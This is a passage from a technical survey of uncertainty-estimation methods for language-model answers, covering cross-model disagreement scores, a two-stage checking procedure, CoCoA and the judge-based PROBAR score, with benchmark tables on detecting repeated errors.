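$$U = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Deg}_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{Deg}_{\text{cross}}$$

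Here $\mathrm{Deg}_{\text{self}}$ is the usual Deg, $\mathrm{Deg}_{\text{cross}}$ is 1 minus the average similarity between the two models' answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second model.

Suppose the first model names Athens ten times and the second names Olympia ten times. Deg is 0 within the first model and 1 between the models, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the combined score is 0.5. If both models always named Olympia, the combined score would be 0. Deg within the first model is 0 in both cases, so only the comparison with the second model distinguishes them. If the second model always gave the right answer and the entailment model made no mistakes, the average similarity between the two models' answers would equal the first model's accuracy on that question.

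A real second model is less reliable, but Xue and colleagues found that it still helped. They trained a network on both matrices to estimate the best achievable AUROC, and this estimate was clearly higher than the one for a single model. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the weighted average came close to the higher estimate. On TriviaQA, even models weaker than Llama 3 70B improved the detection of its errors. This matters because a system with a stronger second model could often do better by using that model's answers instead.

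The second model can cost far more than the first. Checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds about ten times the original computation. To limit this cost, Xue and colleagues use two stages:

1. If the first model's answers agree closely, the system accepts the answer. If they disagree strongly, it rejects the answer.
2. In between, it samples answers from the second model and decides by how far they differ from the first model's.

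The table shows the largest gain in AUROC with Llama 3 70B as the second model, averaged over the first models. It also shows the share of questions that needed a check to get most of that gain.

| Dataset | Largest gain | Checks for 70% of the gain | Checks for 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.10 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

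The gains are larger than kernel language entropy's typical improvement of 0.01 to 0.04 over semantic entropy. But getting 95% of the gain still requires checking roughly three-quarters of the questions or more, so skipping the rest saves only a modest amount of work.

The two-stage procedure accepts answers without a check when the samples agree closely, so it can miss errors that the model repeats across samples. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that when one model's own samples agree, disagreement between models is higher on wrong answers than on correct ones. This suggests using at least some of the checks on answers that look certain.

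Comparing two models still misses the errors that both make repeatedly. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. That overlap is small, but Llama is the larger model and probably knows more of the answers, so two similar models might share more errors. Simhi and colleagues compared models of similar size on questions that both could answer. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, both got 9% to 16% wrong. If the two models made equally many such errors, each shared about 17% to 28% of its errors with the other, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer.

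The second model can help without generating any answers. For the last row of the earlier table, Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answer through the second model and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. On science questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B, adding Llama 3.2 3B raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. This approach needs labelled answers and access to both models' hidden states.

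A second model's answers don't help with questions that have several good answers. If the first model names ten desert animals and the second names ten others, the cross-model distance is at its maximum. *Uncovering Confident Failures* instead measures the gap between the similarity of answers within each model and across models. If both models choose evenly among the same ten animals, both similarities are about 0.1 and the gap is close to zero. But adding this gap to the first model's own disagreement would still give a high total.

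### Combining token probabilities with agreement

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, add information from the first model itself. Their score for an answer $y_*$ multiplies a token-based uncertainty $u$ by the answer's average dissimilarity to $M$ samples:

$$U_{\mathrm{CoCoA}} = u(y_*) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y_*, y_i)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between two answers, and $u$ can be the answer's negative log-probability, its perplexity or its average token entropy. Unlike SE, CoCoA doesn't add up the probabilities of the other samples. Vashurin and colleagues avoid this because a model can assign very different probabilities to answers with the same meaning.

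They tested CoCoA on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The table gives prediction–rejection ratios averaged over the three models.

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE | 0.453 | 0.430 | 0.164 |
| Deg | 0.477 | 0.384 | 0.191 |
| Perplexity | 0.582 | 0.613 | 0.366 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.610 | 0.670 | 0.377 |

CoCoA outperforms SE by a wide margin on every task, but perplexity alone accounts for most of that margin. Multiplying perplexity by dissimilarity adds 0.03 on question answering, 0.06 on translation and 0.01 on summarisation.

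CoCoA's advantage over SE almost disappeared in *Why Don't You Know?*, which used mostly instruction-tuned models and had GPT-5 grade the answers. On questions with one right answer, the best version of CoCoA scored 0.605, compared with 0.589 for SE and 0.644 for semantic density.

CoCoA can't detect an error that every sample repeats. It multiplies an uncertainty score based on the answer's probability by the answer's dissimilarity to the samples, so if all the samples match the answer, the product is zero however low the probability is. Adding the two parts would keep the probability information, but Vashurin and colleagues found that multiplying worked better across their tasks. Adding may not help much with repeated errors anyway, since answer probability had an AUROC of only 0.56 on them in Tan and colleagues' tests.

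When a question has several good answers, both parts of the product rise, because each answer has a lower probability and less support from the samples. In *Why Don't You Know?*, the best version's score fell from 0.605 to 0.413 when questions had several right answers, which put it slightly below SE.

### Judging each answer on its merits

To allow for legitimate variety, Ilia and Aziz have a judge decide whether each sampled answer is an acceptable reply to the question, instead of comparing the answers with one another. The judge sees no reference answer. The confidence score, PROBAR, is the share of samples the judge accepts. Ten different desert animals would score 1, and ten wrong names for a singer would score 0. Ten repetitions of "Athens" would also score 0 if the judge correctly rejected that answer.

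In tests on the 2022 OPT models, with ten samples per question, PROBAR predicted errors better than SE on both clear and ambiguous questions. The tasks included questions about a supplied passage, general-knowledge questions and next-word prediction.

Some of this gain probably came from the judge's own knowledge. For the questions about a passage, Ilia and Aziz used Mistral Nemo, a much newer model than OPT, and gave it the passage. A stronger judge can correct a weaker model on questions of any kind, so the test doesn't show how well PROBAR would work if the judge were no stronger than the model under test. If the judge makes the same mistake of treating Zeus as the patron god of Athens, it will accept all ten answers, and PROBAR will be 1.
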